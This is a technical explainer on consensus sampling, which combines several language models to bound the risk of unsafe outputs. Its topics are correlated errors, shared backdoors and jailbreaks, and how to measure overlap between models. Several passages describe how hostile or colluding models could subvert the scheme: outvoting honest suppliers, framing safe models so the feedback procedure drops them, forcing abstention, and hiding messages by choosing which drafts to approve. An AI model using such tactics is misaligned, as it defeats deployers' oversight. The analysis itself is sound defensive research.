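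Even unrelated models would agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Differences between pairs of models are more informative. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added about 8. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2 points, whereas an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. On both leaderboards, more accurate models shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for the other factors.

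Choosing worse models for the sake of variety may not be worthwhile. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, employers using the latest models found better applicants than employers using randomly chosen ones, even though the latest models' errors were more correlated.

In a smaller study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events and found a more striking result, an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This figure overstates how alike the models are, because their errors on each question are measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common.

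### Predicting which models will fail together

The developer's name is a crude guide to which models will fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better one by comparing the models' ordinary writing. They had no records of how the models were made, so they inferred "generative-process diversity" from that writing.

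They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They then compared responses using a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting its patterns. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) is the compressed length of x followed by y, the distance between the two texts is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y)).

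For example, if two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, the distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. Two identical texts have a distance near zero because the second copy adds almost nothing to the compressed size.

This distance partly reflects which characters a model uses. To remove that part, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response, measured the distances again, and kept only the differences between models that the shuffled versions couldn't predict. Before this correction, pairs that were further apart failed together slightly more often, so a deployer who skipped it would choose the wrong models.

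To measure failure, they had the same models answer ten unrelated sets of test questions, five times per question. They counted how often a pair gave the same wrong answer and subtracted the rate expected by chance. They estimated this chance rate from each model's error rate and how strongly the other 36 models converged on the same wrong answer to each question, so unlike the one-third baseline, it allows for tempting wrong answers.

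Models that wrote less alike shared fewer errors. The rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after allowing for accuracy and similarity in meaning. It was negative on all ten tests but clearly different from zero on only four. Excess agreement was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the least similar.

The effect is modest. The measure explains about 5% of the remaining variation in the rankings (the square of the correlation), and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou looked only at pairs, and they leave open whether choosing distant models improves a combined system. A deployer could reasonably use the measure to decide between two otherwise equal candidates, but not as proof that the models in a pool fail independently.

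### Shared errors and shared malice

All of this evidence concerns ordinary mistakes, whereas the case for consensus sampling rests largely on the threat of deliberate harm. A low error correlation doesn't rule out a shared backdoor. A developer could plant the same backdoor in two models with different architectures and training data, and their answers to test questions would still differ as much as those of any two unrelated models, because neither would misbehave until the secret trigger appeared.

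A high correlation between two models suggests a common origin, which is one way a backdoor could reach both. It isn't evidence of malice, since two honest models may have learned the same misconception from the same website.

Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and on those questions they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A deployer who saw this should ask the suppliers to explain it before counting the models as two separate ones.

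Testing on the unsafe behaviour itself would be more relevant, but this is hard because such behaviour is rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the acceptable failure rate is extremely low. To be 95% confident that two models fail together less than once in a million requests, a tester would need about three million random requests without a joint failure. The tester would also have to recognise every failure, and planted vulnerabilities and hidden messages are designed to go unnoticed.

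### Backdoors and universal jailbreaks

A backdoor defeats the guarantee only if it is in more than k − s models. With k = 5 and s = 3, an adversary must get it into at least three of the five.

The risk rises abruptly when the number of models with the backdoor goes from two to three out of five. Suppose that, on the triggering prompt, models with the backdoor always write the unsafe output D and safe models never do. With two backdoored models, the three smallest scores for D are all zero, so the system never returns it. With three, the smallest scores are 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of one third. The system then returns D with probability one third in each round, or about 70% within R = 3 rounds. It cannot return a safe output, because the three backdoored models give every safe output a score of zero.

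Using independent suppliers helps most against backdoors, because an adversary usually has to plant them before the company uses the models, and would have to break into each supplier separately. If the adversary has a 1% chance of compromising any one supplier, and the attempts are independent, the chance of compromising at least three out of five is about one in 100,000.

Jailbreaks are different because an attacker can keep trying new prompts. Suppose each prompt has a 5% chance of jailbreaking each of the five models, again independently. About one prompt in 860 will work on at least three of them, so an attacker who tries 2,000 prompts has a 90% chance of finding one, even if the models share no weakness.

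A single prompt may well defeat every model in a real pool, since "universal" jailbreaks work on many models at once. The study that Kalai and colleagues cite for this dates from 2019, so it can't show how common such prompts are today. Even if one prompt defeats every model, the system might still abstain, because the models may produce different harmful texts, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

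### Looking for shared origins

These results suggest counting how many models each possible shared cause of unsafe behavior would affect. If the number is greater than k − s, that cause alone could break the assumption.

Here is an invented pool with five developers and s = 3.

| Model | Developer | Base model | Company that runs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | P | P's own | P |
| 2 | Q | P's, adapted by Q | Q |
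| 3 | R | P's, adapted by R | H |
| 4 | S | S's own | H |
| 5 | T | T's own | H |

The pool is less diverse than it looks. Models 1, 2 and 3 are all adapted from company P's base model, so a backdoor in that model would affect all three if it survived the adaptations. Company H runs models 3, 4 and 5, and could tamper with them without changing their training. Either company alone can therefore defeat a system that is supposed to tolerate two unsafe models.

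The developer is the easiest item to check but often the least informative, because a developer may adapt somebody else's base model (the general-purpose model from which a specialised one starts). The deployer should therefore ask for every earlier model that a candidate was built from. Kim and colleagues could compare base architectures only on Hugging Face, where the models are open, because that information was not consistently available for the models on HELM, many of which are proprietary.

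Overlap in training data is even harder to check. If an attacker plants vulnerable code on a public website, several developers may each collect it and train their models on the same poisoned data without ever being in contact. The deployer can ask each developer whether it trained on the same public collections as the others, or on text written by another model in the pool. If a developer won't answer, the deployer has no grounds for treating its model as independent, though the refusal doesn't necessarily mean the model is unsafe.

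The firm that delivers a model matters because it can change the model's outputs and probabilities before they reach the deployer. Tieman and Markou accessed 29 of their 38 models through one intermediary, OpenRouter. That is convenient for research, but a deployer who did the same would let one company alter the outputs and probabilities of most models in the pool.

The prompt can also cause models to fail together, because they all receive it. In the experiment with coding agents, unclear parts of the specification produced the same bug in many programs. A deployer can reduce this risk by rewriting ambiguous instructions, although Knight and Leveson still found joint failures after revising theirs.

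One actor may pose as several suppliers. If a deployer adds any model that outsiders offer, an attacker can submit the same hostile model under four names and outvote three honest suppliers. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* notes that its method needs protection against models that forge one another's identities, and proposes cryptographic tools such as a blockchain. These tools can prove which key signed a report, but one person can hold many keys. The deployer therefore has to establish who owns each supplier, using evidence such as company records and contracts, and limit how many models each owner can have in the pool.

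Following these criteria too strictly can make the system abstain more often, because the output distributions of very different models may overlap little.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

A deployer might try to work out which models are reliable from their answers, instead of relying on what suppliers disclose. The classic method comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, for cases in which several observers classify the same items and nobody knows the right answers. It starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each observer's error rates against that guess. It then improves the guess by weighting the observers according to their error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

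A simplified example shows why this can work. Three models judge whether pieces of code are vulnerable. They are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Models 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. Models 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and models 2 and 3 agree 62%. The deployer sees only these three agreement rates.

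Let a_i be the accuracy of model i, and let x_i = 2a_i − 1. If the errors are independent and equally likely on safe and vulnerable code, then for any two models

2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = x_i × x_j.

The three agreement rates give products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve model 1 and dividing by the third gives x_1² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So x_1 is 0.8 and model 1's accuracy is 90%. The deployer has found this without knowing any of the correct answers.

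However, x_1 could also be −0.8. Models that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would produce the same agreement rates, because reversing every model's answers doesn't change how often they agree. The deployer has to assume that the models are mostly right, which is close to the assumption the method was supposed to test.

Collusion does more damage. Suppose model 1 is honest and right 90% of the time, while models 2 and 3 belong to the same attacker, always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time. Each of them agrees with model 1 only 58% of the time. The same formula now gives models 2 and 3 an accuracy of 100% and model 1 only 58%, so a deployer who drops the lowest-rated model removes the only honest one.

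This can happen without an attacker. Developers often use one language model's answers to mark those of another, and Kim and colleagues tested how this affects the scores. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It marked more accurate models wrong whenever they correctly answered a question it got wrong, so this method can underrate the models most worth keeping.

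Knight and Leveson had warned about the same thing in software testing. Some engineers had proposed running two versions of a program on many inputs and treating the output as correct whenever the two agreed, but this method can't detect an error that both versions make.

A model with a backdoor behaves well until its trigger appears, so it will get a high rating from these estimates, just as it would pass ordinary tests.

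### Dropping a model after an unsafe output

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposes learning from failures instead. Its feedback procedure, F-RCS, works alongside a variant of consensus sampling that always returns an answer. F-RCS records which model gave each output the highest probability. If someone later finds an output unsafe, the system excludes the model recorded for it when handling similar prompts.

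The reasoning is plausible, because an attacker who wants a particular output has to make some model likely to write it. In the four-output example from the previous section, model 3 gave the unsafe output D a probability of 0.90 and the others each gave it 0.01. If D gets through and someone recognises it, the procedure correctly drops model 3.

In the paper's simulation, around 90% of the models that the procedure flagged were unsafe. That figure doesn't show how many unsafe models the procedure missed. The researchers created the unsafe models by altering the output probabilities of three real Qwen models. They counted a response as safe if a safe model had produced it, without judging its content. The 90% figure therefore can't show how well the procedure would work with an evaluator who misses some unsafe outputs and flags some safe ones.

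Even if the 90% figure is accurate, one in ten removals will discard a safe model. If these errors are independent, five removals have a 41% chance of discarding at least one safe model.

A hostile model could also cause such errors deliberately. Suppose model 3 lowers its probability for D from 0.90 to 0.005. The safe models still write D 1% of the time, so D will occasionally be output. When that happens, a safe model has the highest score, and the procedure drops it. The pool then has one safe model and one hostile one, although s is still 2. The hostile model only has to give the safe models' rare mistakes a slightly lower probability than they do, and it never has to write anything unsafe.

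A colluding majority can do this more efficiently, because its models can also agree on which safe outputs to support while they wait for the honest models to make a mistake. The procedure never starts for harms that nobody can detect, since it depends on someone finding the output unsafe.

The recorded probabilities are still useful evidence. If one model repeatedly gave unsafe outputs far more probability than every other model did, the deployer has good reason to investigate it. A small difference on a single output is a much weaker reason to remove a model, particularly when losing one more safe model would leave fewer than s safe models.

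## Measuring and increasing the overlap between models

A pool of three safe models from unrelated suppliers can still be useless if the models word the same answer differently. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. One model always writes "Canberra", another always writes "The capital is Canberra" and the third always writes "It's Canberra". All three are right, but each model gives the other two answers a probability of zero. With s = 2, consensus sampling rejects every candidate and always abstains, because it compares the probabilities of exact texts.

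### What overlap measures

The overlap of two models, which adds up the smaller of their two probabilities for each output, also equals one minus the total variation distance. That distance is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities, ignoring signs:

overlap = 1 − ½ × (sum over y of |p_1(y) − p_2(y)|).

In the four-output example, the two safe models differ by 0.10 on A, 0.10 on B, 0.20 on C and 0 on D. Half the total is 0.20, and subtracting that from 1 again gives an overlap of 0.80. Overlap ranges from 0 for models that never write the same text to 1 for identical models.

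The three models in the example together have an overlap of 0.10 + 0 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.11. Adding a model to a set can never raise the set's overlap. But the limit on abstention that Kalai and colleagues prove depends on the overlap among the safe models, so a hostile model can't reduce that overlap to zero.

### How overlap shrinks with length

Small differences in wording add up over a long text. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, the sum over all outputs y of √(p_1(y) × p_2(y)), is a convenient way to calculate their combined effect. It is at least as large as the overlap, because the smaller of two probabilities is at most the square root of their product. If each token is chosen independently of the tokens before it, the coefficient for the whole text is the product of the coefficients at each position.

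Suppose the coefficient is 0.99 at each of 500 positions. The models must then be quite similar at each one. For example, the coefficient is about 0.99 when one model chooses between two words with probabilities 0.50 and 0.50, and the other with 0.64 and 0.36. The coefficient for the whole text is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, so the overlap is at most 0.0066. If the models face that two-word choice at every position, the overlap is about 0.0014.

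The calculation treats each position in the text as independent, which isn't how real models write. Kalai and colleagues reply that a good model adapts to the style of the text so far. If the first half follows one punctuation convention, the model will probably continue with it, even if it would have started with another.

Two models can overlap much more if each makes a recurring stylistic choice once and sticks to it. Suppose model 1 uses double quotation marks 70% of the time, model 2 uses them 30% of the time, and a text needs 20 pairs of quotation marks. If the models choose again for each pair, their overlap is about 0.065. If they choose only once, the overlap is 0.60 regardless of the number of pairs.

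The reply works for conventions, but a long answer also contains many new decisions, such as which example to give or what to name a variable. Overlap depends more on the number of these decisions than on the number of tokens, and longer answers still contain more of them. Kalai and colleagues warn that overlap may be exponentially small in the output length for language models not designed for overlap.

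### Measurements so far

In their language experiment, Vyas and colleagues also measured the per-token overlap between the two partial models, which they had trained in the same way. The average of log₂(1/overlap) was 0.228 bits for models with 350 million parameters and 0.508 bits for models with 125 million, corresponding to typical overlaps of about 0.85 and 0.70.

Kalai and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that even identically trained models may overlap little on long texts. The experiment didn't measure whole texts, and multiplying the token overlaps gives only a lower bound, but another of its results allows a rough upper bound. For the square-root version of CP-Δ, Vyas and colleagues measured the divergence of the combined model from each original. The larger of the two divergences averaged 0.058 bits per token for the bigger models, so the mean of the two lies between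 0.029 and 0.058 bits. This mean equals log₂(1/c), where c is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, so c is typically between 0.96 and 0.98. Over 500 independent tokens, the overlap would be at most about 0.00004. Adaptation to style would raise this figure, and larger models might too.

Another experiment puts an upper bound on the overlap of whole answers without assuming independence. The experimenter picks one of two models at random and shows its answer to a judge, who has to name the model. The best possible judge is right with probability 1 − overlap/2, so if a classifier has accuracy a, the overlap is at most 2 × (1 − a).

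In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers on 10,000 answers per model and tested them on another 1,000. The last column below gives an upper limit on the average overlap across their prompts, calculated by applying the formula to the classifiers' accuracies.

| Pair of models | Classifier accuracy | Overlap at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 | 99.9% | 0.002 |
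| GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | 97.2% | 0.056 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before and after instruction training | 96.8% | 0.064 |
| Qwen2.5 with 14 and 72 billion parameters | 85.5% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters | 63.1% | 0.74 |

Suppose GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are the safe models in a pool of three, and a hostile third model assigns almost no probability to their answers. The acceptance mass is then half the overlap between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so it is at most 0.028. With three rounds, the system would abstain on at least 92% of requests like those in the study.

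Low accuracy doesn't prove that the overlap is high, because a better classifier might tell the outputs apart more accurately. For example, Sun and colleagues had one Llama model answer with random sampling and also with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Their classifier identified which method produced an answer only 59.6% of the time. But greedy decoding puts all its probability on a single text, so the overlap is the probability of that text under random sampling, which is tiny for most long answers.

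These models date from 2024. For newer ones, developers measure the same quantity one token at a time in speculative decoding, which makes a large model write faster. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large target model checks them all at once. The system accepts a proposed token x with probability min(1, p_target(x) / p_draft(x)). *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains that the acceptance rate equals the overlap of the two next-token distributions, which is the sum over all possible tokens of the smaller of the two models' probabilities, so an acceptance rate of 80% means a token overlap of 0.80.

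Such acceptance rates are weaker evidence of overlap in a pool than they seem, because developers usually train draft models to imitate their targets. *TVP* (2026) points out that, for a given context, reducing the total variation distance between draft and target is the same as raising the chance of acceptance. A high rate therefore shows how much overlap training can achieve, but independent suppliers don't train their models to overlap.

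Acceptance rates can also be biased because checking stops at the first rejected token, so the system mostly reaches later positions when the text is easy to predict. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) logged about 39 million sequences of checks on Qwen3-8B and corrected for this bias by grouping tokens by the target model's uncertainty.

Some systems accept a token only if it is the target's most probable one. *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) distinguishes this method from the random version. The acceptance rate under this method doesn't equal the overlap. If one model gives two words probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and the other gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the models never match under this rule, even though their overlap is 0.98.

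Direct measurements of overlap between whole answers from independently developed current models are hard to find. In the simulations in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, consensus sampling abstained about 72% of the time even though most of the models were safe. That suggests low overlap, but the figure combines several pool sizes and round limits, and the safe distributions all came from one developer's models.

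The image experiment of Kalai and colleagues doesn't show whether different image models overlap, because both safe sources were the same model and their overlap was 1 by design. The hostile source assigned zero probability to the safe sources' images, so the acceptance mass was one half and the expected abstention rates were 50% with one round and 6% with four. The system abstained on 37% of 30 prompts with one round and on none with four, which is consistent with these rates.

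### Estimating overlap from samples

A deployer who can sample and score outputs can estimate the overlap of two models on a prompt as follows:

1. Draw many outputs from model 1.
2. For each output y, calculate min(1, p_2(y) / p_1(y)).
3. Take the average.

For the two safe models in the example, step 2 gives 0.8 for A, 0.67 for B, and 1 for C and D. The average, weighted by how often model 1 produces each output, is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.80. With 400 draws, the standard error is at most 0.02. For a larger set that includes model 1, the smallest probability that any model in the set assigns to y replaces p_2(y).

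The deployer doesn't know which models are safe, but can estimate the overlap between every pair. To predict how often the system will abstain, it is simpler to run one round of consensus sampling many times and average the acceptance probabilities, which estimates the acceptance mass directly. Both estimates apply to one prompt, and an average over many prompts can hide a type of request that the system never answers.

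The estimate fails when the overlap is tiny. Suppose two models share only one stock answer, which each gives once in a million responses. A thousand draws will almost certainly miss it, so the estimate will be zero. Repeating the test will almost certainly give zero again, which makes the result look more reliable than it is.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for a general family of combined models in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. One member of the family gives each output a probability proportional to the smallest probability any model gives it, and the sum of these smallest probabilities is the overlap. They cite a result that the number of samples needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the divergence between the combined distribution and the one that supplies the samples. In this case, about 1/overlap draws are enough to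 start finding the shared outputs, which means a million draws if the overlap is one in a million.

A failed estimate is still useful. If a thousand draws all give values near zero, the deployer can be 95% confident that the overlap is below about 0.003. That is reason enough to change the pool for a system with only a few rounds, even without an exact figure.

The scores must also describe the distribution the model samples from. Many services discard improbable tokens before sampling, which gives any text containing a discarded token a probability of zero. The Qwen3-8B study turned this truncation off and removed data with mismatched temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.

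Models from different developers often split the same text into different tokens, which creates false disagreement if the deployer compares scores token by token. In one common method, described in *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025), a model gives zero probability to any token missing from its own vocabulary. Chan and colleagues avoid the problem by converting every model's token probabilities into probabilities over bytes, the units in which computers store text.

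### Ways to increase overlap

Running more rounds makes an answer more likely but doesn't change the overlap. Increasing the overlap requires changing what the models write. Kalai and colleagues suggest several ways to do this but haven't tested any of them.

The simplest way to increase overlap is to ask for short or tightly constrained outputs. If one model answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and another does so 80% of the time, and both otherwise answer "no", their overlap is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues also expect substantial overlap for chemical formulas and factual identifications.

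Asking models to be brief probably won't make their outputs overlap enough. When Sun and colleagues asked four models for a single paragraph of at most 100 words, a classifier identified which model wrote a response 93.0% of the time, compared with 96.3% without the instruction. Asking for plain text lowered this to 91.4%. Restricting the models to a fixed list of answers would work better, but it rules out most of what people use them for. It can also weaken the guarantee, because the probability of a wrong choice from a short list is seldom as low as one in a million. If the safe models wrongly approve a dangerous transaction 2% of the time, the risk bound with three rounds is 6%.

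The deployer could also run one model several times with different system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's request), each written to prevent a different kind of harm. The copies share vocabulary and tendencies, so they should overlap more than unrelated models do. They also share their weights, so a backdoor that works under all the prompts would leave no safe copy. Chan and colleagues tested combinations of prompts on one model, but to improve accuracy, not safety. Even a small change to a prompt can alter which completions are probable. In their demonstration with GPT-2, "James Baldwin" was a probable completion of "My favorite author is" but an improbable one of "My favorite physicist is".

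Other proposals rely on a small model that is too weak to hide messages or plant subtle vulnerabilities. Several large models each write a short hint, and the small model writes the answer. The deployer could give each hint to a separate copy of the small model and then apply consensus sampling to the copies. Their answers would share the small model's style and differ only where the hints caused them to.

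The hints are the weak point because a hostile large model can use one to recommend, for example, an insecure library, and the small model may lack the knowledge to reject it. If the deployer instead puts all the hints into one prompt, a single hostile hint can influence every copy of the small model. The small model's ability also limits the answer, since a short hint can't convey all of a large model's knowledge.

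Large models could instead act as gatekeepers, which read the small model's finished answer and decide whether it is valid. Gatekeepers only answer yes or no, so differences in their style don't matter. A hostile gatekeeper can't write anything itself, but it can refuse good answers, and it can send a message by choosing which answers to let through. For example, it can send ten bits by choosing one of 1,024 equally acceptable drafts.

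The larger problem is how rarely a weak model produces a valid answer to a hard question. Let V be the set of outputs that the gatekeepers accept. If the system keeps drawing until it gets one, then

risk ≤ p_small(U) / p_small(V).

Suppose the small model writes something unsafe once in a million times and something valid once in 10,000 times. The system then needs about 10,000 drafts per answer, which raises the bound on its risk from one in a million to one in 100. The actual risk is lower if the gatekeepers also reject most unsafe outputs, but they are least likely to detect hidden messages and planted vulnerabilities.

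The most ambitious proposal is to train all the models towards one canonical distribution, a shared standard for how to answer each prompt. If the prompt asks for a proof of a theorem, the standard could be the small model's distribution restricted to valid proofs. The small model would almost never find a valid proof, but large models could learn to write proofs as it would if it found them. Kalai and colleagues also suggest training the large models to stay close to the small one while meeting other standards of validity.

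Speculative decoding suggests that part of this is feasible, because developers already train one model to match another token by token. It doesn't show that several independent developers could do so for long answers, or that the models would remain safe. A canonical distribution also introduces a new shared cause of failure, because if the small model habitually uses an insecure function, every large model learns to use it too.

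### Balancing diversity and overlap

The previous section recommended models with different origins because one fault is less likely to affect several of them. Such models also tend to word their outputs differently. In Sun and colleagues' results, the pair with the most room for overlap is two Qwen models from the same developer, while the chat models from different developers overlap by less than 0.06. Three copies of one model overlap completely and offer no protection.

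Two models can have high overlap without sharing faults. Suppose both follow the same safe distribution 99% of the time and each has a different fault the other 1% of the time. Their overlap is 0.99, yet they have no unsafe output in common. Such models are hard to produce because the usual ways of making models alike, such as training them on the same data, can copy faults along with wording. Sun and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's text can inherit many of its habits.

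A deployer can reduce the conflict by deciding which common cause is most worrying and letting the models share everything else. In their image experiment, Vyas and colleagues trained two partial models on separate data but with the same random noise, so that the models would produce similar images. The noise was independent of the training images, so sharing it gave neither model access to the other's data.

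A company that fears poisoned documents could copy this arrangement by training three models in the same way on three separate parts of its data. If all the poison is in one part, the other two models stay clean and should still produce similar outputs. This wouldn't protect against a dishonest developer who trains all three models. To guard against that, the company needs separate developers, and could ask them to follow the same published rules for formatting, naming and layout. Such rules might remove many arbitrary differences without requiring the developers to share data or weights, but it is unknown how much overlap they would add.

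## Choosing the subset size and the number of rounds

After choosing a pool of models, a deployer must choose the subset size s and the number of rounds R. More rounds make an answer more likely but raise the risk bound in proportion. The subset size is harder to choose. In each round, the probability of drawing and accepting an output y is g(y), the mean of its s smallest scores. A larger s brings larger scores into that mean, so g(y) rises or stays the same, and the system answers at least as often. But the guarantee is relative to the safest s models, so a larger s also requires more of the models to be safe.

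### The same example with three values of s

In the four-output example, models 1 and 2 are safe and each produce the unsafe output D 1% of the time, while model 3 produces it 90% of the time. The table shows the results for R = 3, which are calculated from the example's invented probabilities and don't come from Kalai and colleagues.

| s | Acceptance mass Z | Requests with no answer | Requests answered with D | Share of answers that are D | Risk bound |
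| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.11 | 70% | 2.7% | 9.1% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.455 | 16% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 3% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 31% | 31% | 92% |

With s = 3 the system accepts everything, because the three smallest scores are all the scores. It simply picks a model at random.

Kalai and colleagues write that a smaller s gives safer outputs. This is true of the worst-case bound, which is R times the average risk of the s safest models, because that average can't fall when s rises. It needn't be true of the realised risk, which is how often this particular system returns D, and s = 1 does worse here than s = 2. The realised risk equals the chance of returning D in one round multiplied by the expected number of rounds.

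The chance of returning D in any one round is 0.01 for both s = 1 and s = 2, since the two smallest scores for D are both 0.01. But the expected number of rounds is 2.7 with s = 1 and 1.8 with s = 2. Model 3 gives B and C a score of zero, so with s = 1 the system always rejects them and draws again, with another chance of returning D each time. The bound doesn't reflect this difference because it is calculated as if all R rounds take place.

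With R = 1, a smaller s can never increase the realised risk. With R = 3, a small change to the numbers reverses the result. If model 2 never wrote D and wrote C 40% of the time instead of 39%, the system would never return D with s = 1 but would return it on 0.9% of requests with s = 2. A deployer who doesn't know which outputs are unsafe can't tell these two cases apart.

The deployer can measure Z, however, and Z limits the risk among the answers that users actually see. Kalai and colleagues prove that consensus sampling with unlimited rounds has a risk factor of 1/Z, and that no system that always answers can guarantee a lower factor against every possible choice of the s safe models. Since the number of rounds doesn't change the mix of answers, it follows that

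risk among answers ≤ (average risk of the s safest models) / Z

for any R. In the example this gives 0.01 / 0.11 = 9.1% for s = 1 and 0.01 / 0.455 = 2.2% for s = 2, exactly the shares in the table. A low acceptance mass is therefore a safety concern as well as an inconvenience. Adding rounds to make up for it doesn't help: with s = 1, the system would need 16 rounds to answer as often as it does with s = 2 and three rounds, and it would then return D on 7.7% of requests.

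### The limit on abstention with a safe majority

The risk bound holds for any s, but a hostile model might still push Z down to zero. Kalai and colleagues show that it can't do so if the safe models are a majority and overlap enough. Suppose s is greater than k/2. Among the safe models, find the k − s + 1 that overlap most, and call their overlap Δ. Then

probability of abstention ≤ (1 − Δ/s)^R.

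The proof uses a counting argument. If we sort the k scores of an output y from lowest to highest, only k − s of them come after the s-th smallest. Any group of k − s + 1 models must therefore include at least one whose score is no higher than the s-th smallest, so the s-th smallest score is at least as high as the lowest score in the group.

The mean of the s smallest scores is at least the s-th smallest divided by s, because scores cannot be negative. Summing this over all outputs gives Z ≥ Δ/s, and the limit follows because the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. The safe majority ensures that k − s + 1 is at most s, so a group of k − s + 1 models can consist entirely of safe models. Δ then depends only on their scores, and the hostile models cannot lower it.

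For three models with s = 2, the group is a pair. If the two safe models have an overlap of 0.2, then Z is at least 0.1, and the system abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. This bound is 10.9% after 21 rounds and 9.8% after 22. A deployer who wants to abstain on fewer than 10% of requests should plan for 22 rounds, which also raises the guaranteed risk factor to 22.

On a prompt where the overlap really is 0.2, the expected number of rounds is at most (1 − 0.9²²) / 0.1, or about 9. The realised risk can't exceed the safe models' average risk multiplied by this number, so the factor is about 9 instead of 22. But the deployer has to choose R before knowing the overlap on each prompt, and only the factor of 22 holds on all prompts.

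The number of rounds grows quickly as overlap shrinks. With an overlap of 0.02, reaching the same target takes 230 rounds. The classifier results in the previous section imply that the average overlap of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 is at most 0.056. If these were the two safe models and the third model gave their answers no support, the system would need at least 82 rounds.

A larger s can help because fewer models must overlap. With k = 5 and s = 3, an output counts towards Δ only if three safe models support it. With s = 4, overlap between the best pair of safe models is enough.

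Suppose that among the safe models the best three overlap by 0.06 and the best two by 0.40. These numbers are invented, but the gap is plausible because a third model usually words things differently from the other two.

| Setting for k = 5 | Models that must overlap | Their overlap | Lower limit on Z | Rounds for under 10% abstention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s = 3 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 114 |
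| s = 4 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 22 |

The drawback of s = 4 is that the pool can contain at most one unsafe model, rather than two with s = 3. If each model independently has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the pool exceeds this limit 8% of the time with s = 4 and 0.9% of the time with s = 3.

The proof does not rely on the chosen models being safe. Two unsafe models that overlap with each other raise Z just as two safe ones do, so a system may answer readily because its unsafe models agree.

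### Without a safe majority

If s is k/2 or less, the risk bound still holds but the limit on abstention doesn't, because s hostile models can make the system always abstain. They give a score of zero to everything the safe models write, so the s smallest scores for those outputs are all zero. Each hostile model puts its probability on a different piece of nonsense that no other model supports, so g(y) = 0 for those outputs too. A safe majority prevents this because fewer than s models are then hostile, so at least one of the s smallest scores must come from a safe model.

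With s = 1, a single hostile model can force abstention by giving zero to every answer, however many safe models there are. It can also do this selectively, for example on one topic while supporting ordinary answers on most others. The deployer might accept giving every supplier this power where a wrong answer is far worse than none, since s = 1 makes the weakest assumption about the pool.

Consensus sampling can also abstain on every request without any sabotage. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of the language model Qwen3-8B on different data. Both learned to end every response with a joke, which was the wanted behaviour. One also learned to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:", which stood for unwanted behaviour. Consensus sampling, run with up to 64 rounds and set to assume only one safe model, abstained on all 64 test requests.

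Narang and colleagues attribute this to the strong assumption that only one model is safe. That assumption explains why either model can veto the other's outputs, but no other setting would have worked with this pool, because the only alternative with two models is s = 2, which picks one of them at random and so returns a prefix almost every time. The more basic problem is that each model's fault appeared in nearly all its responses, which left almost no clean text that both were likely to write.

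In another test, the copies had picked up a hidden preference for pandas or eagles instead of a visible prefix. The system now rarely abstained, but it kept more of the preference than one of the researchers' own token-level methods did. This is unsurprising, because with 64 rounds the bound is 64 times the safer model's risk. It therefore guarantees nothing about any behaviour that this model shows in more than one answer in 64, and ordinary models show a preference for an animal often enough to make the bound useless.

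### When s is one too high

If s is too low, the deployer gets fewer answers but keeps the risk bound. If s is too high, the average in the bound includes at least one unsafe model. Suppose s = 4 but only three of five models are safe, and each unsafe model always writes something unsafe. Even if the safe models have no risk, the average risk of the four safest models is 1/4. With R = 3, the bound is 75%.

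The actual risk depends on whether the unsafe models work together. The next table again shows calculations for an invented case. Three identical safe models never write D, two models with the same backdoor always do, and R = 3.

| s | Requests with no answer | Share of answers that are D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | no answers |
| 3 | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 2% | 33% |
| 5 | 0% | 40% |

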